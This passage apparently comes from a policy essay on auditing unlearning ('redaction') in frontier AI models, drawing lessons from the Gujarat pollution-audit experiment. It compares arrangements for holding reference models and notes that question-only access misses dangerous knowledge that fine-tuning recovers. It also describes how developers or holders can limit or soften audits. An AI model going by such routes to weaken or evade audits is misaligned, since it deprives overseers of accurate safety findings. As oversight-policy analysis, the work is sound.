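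Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. AI evaluation differs in at least one important way, since METR takes no cash from the companies it examines. But an evaluator still needs a company's permission to work, and a company free to choose among evaluators can favor the most lenient. The company can also limit what the evaluator examines. When METR investigated OpenAI's July incident, according to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days in the company's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand, and could not query the main model involved.

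Random assignment would be hard to copy because only a handful of organizations can fine-tune a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Choosing at random among so few auditors changes little. Central payment is easier to copy, and the federal clearinghouse that Garcia and Siegel Singh proposed would handle both assignment and fees.

Of the methods used in Gujarat, repeat checks may carry over best to AI audits. A second auditor could rerun a random fifth of the attacks on Heron with fresh questions, but only while the original model exists and only on a machine the second auditor can trust. The engineers in Gujarat took their own samples at the plant, whereas an auditor working on a developer's servers relies on the developer's measurement tools.

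Auditors can be paid for accuracy only if someone knows the right answer. A clearinghouse could test them with a model whose remaining dangerous knowledge it had already measured, perhaps one of the 64 unlearned models that Che and colleagues released. Auditors who reported that no such knowledge remained would lose work.

Honest reports also had consequences in Gujarat. The regulator could have a plant's water and electricity cut off, and had done so to about a tenth of the plants that submitted audits in the year before the study. No regulator has a comparable procedure for responding to a failed redaction, so a developer might do nothing about an honest audit's findings.

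### What each holder could test and hide

Any holder with enough chips can allow every test described here, but the arrangements differ in who can refuse a test and who can keep its result from the public.

| Holder of the reference model | Tests available on it | What could go unreported or be softened |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None after deletion | Errors in the saved scores, which nobody can recheck |
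| The developer | Whatever the developer permits | A successful attack, if the contract allows cuts; a swapped model, if nobody checks its fingerprint |
| A government institute | All, including secret questions | The whole report, or an attack that an intelligence agency wants to use |
| An escrow holder | All, if it can find the staff and chips | A bad result for a client whose next deposit it wants |
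| Several holders jointly | All, once enough of them agree | A test that enough of the holders refuse to open the model for |
| Sealed hardware | Questions so far; fine-tuning and signal comparisons in principle | A test that either side declines to approve |

Deleting the unredacted model weakens the audit less than the first row suggests, because the auditor can still fine-tune the redacted Heron, and fine-tuning is the test that found the most remaining knowledge in unlearned models.

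When the developer holds the models, the terms of the auditor's access matter more than where the audit takes place. SecureBio found a serious fault in an OpenAI model by asking it questions, and the company fixed it, so access on the developer's terms can work when the developer wants to know the answer. A developer that doesn't want to know can, without lying, allow questions but forbid fine-tuning, and representation rerouting would then look almost perfect. A redaction auditor should therefore insist on the right to fine-tune both models and publish the scores, and should report which attacks the developer refused to allow.

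A government institute can do the deepest testing and still tell the public nothing, as the reported halt to CAISI's publications shows. It can also slant a result by releasing only part of it, such as a low score on direct questions without the score after fine-tuning.

An escrow holder paid by its depositors is closest to the old system in Gujarat. Advance payment and a pass mark set by someone else would help, but people the holder doesn't employ would still need to repeat its auditors' checks. Joint holders could do this by each sending their own engineers to a test, although a group of allies might agree not to unlock an embarrassing model.

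A sealed hardware enclave protects the auditor's questions better than the other arrangements do. But the trials so far allowed only questions, the level of access that missed the most surviving knowledge. Until someone demonstrates fine-tuning inside an enclave, giving up fine-tuning to use one is a bad trade for an auditor.
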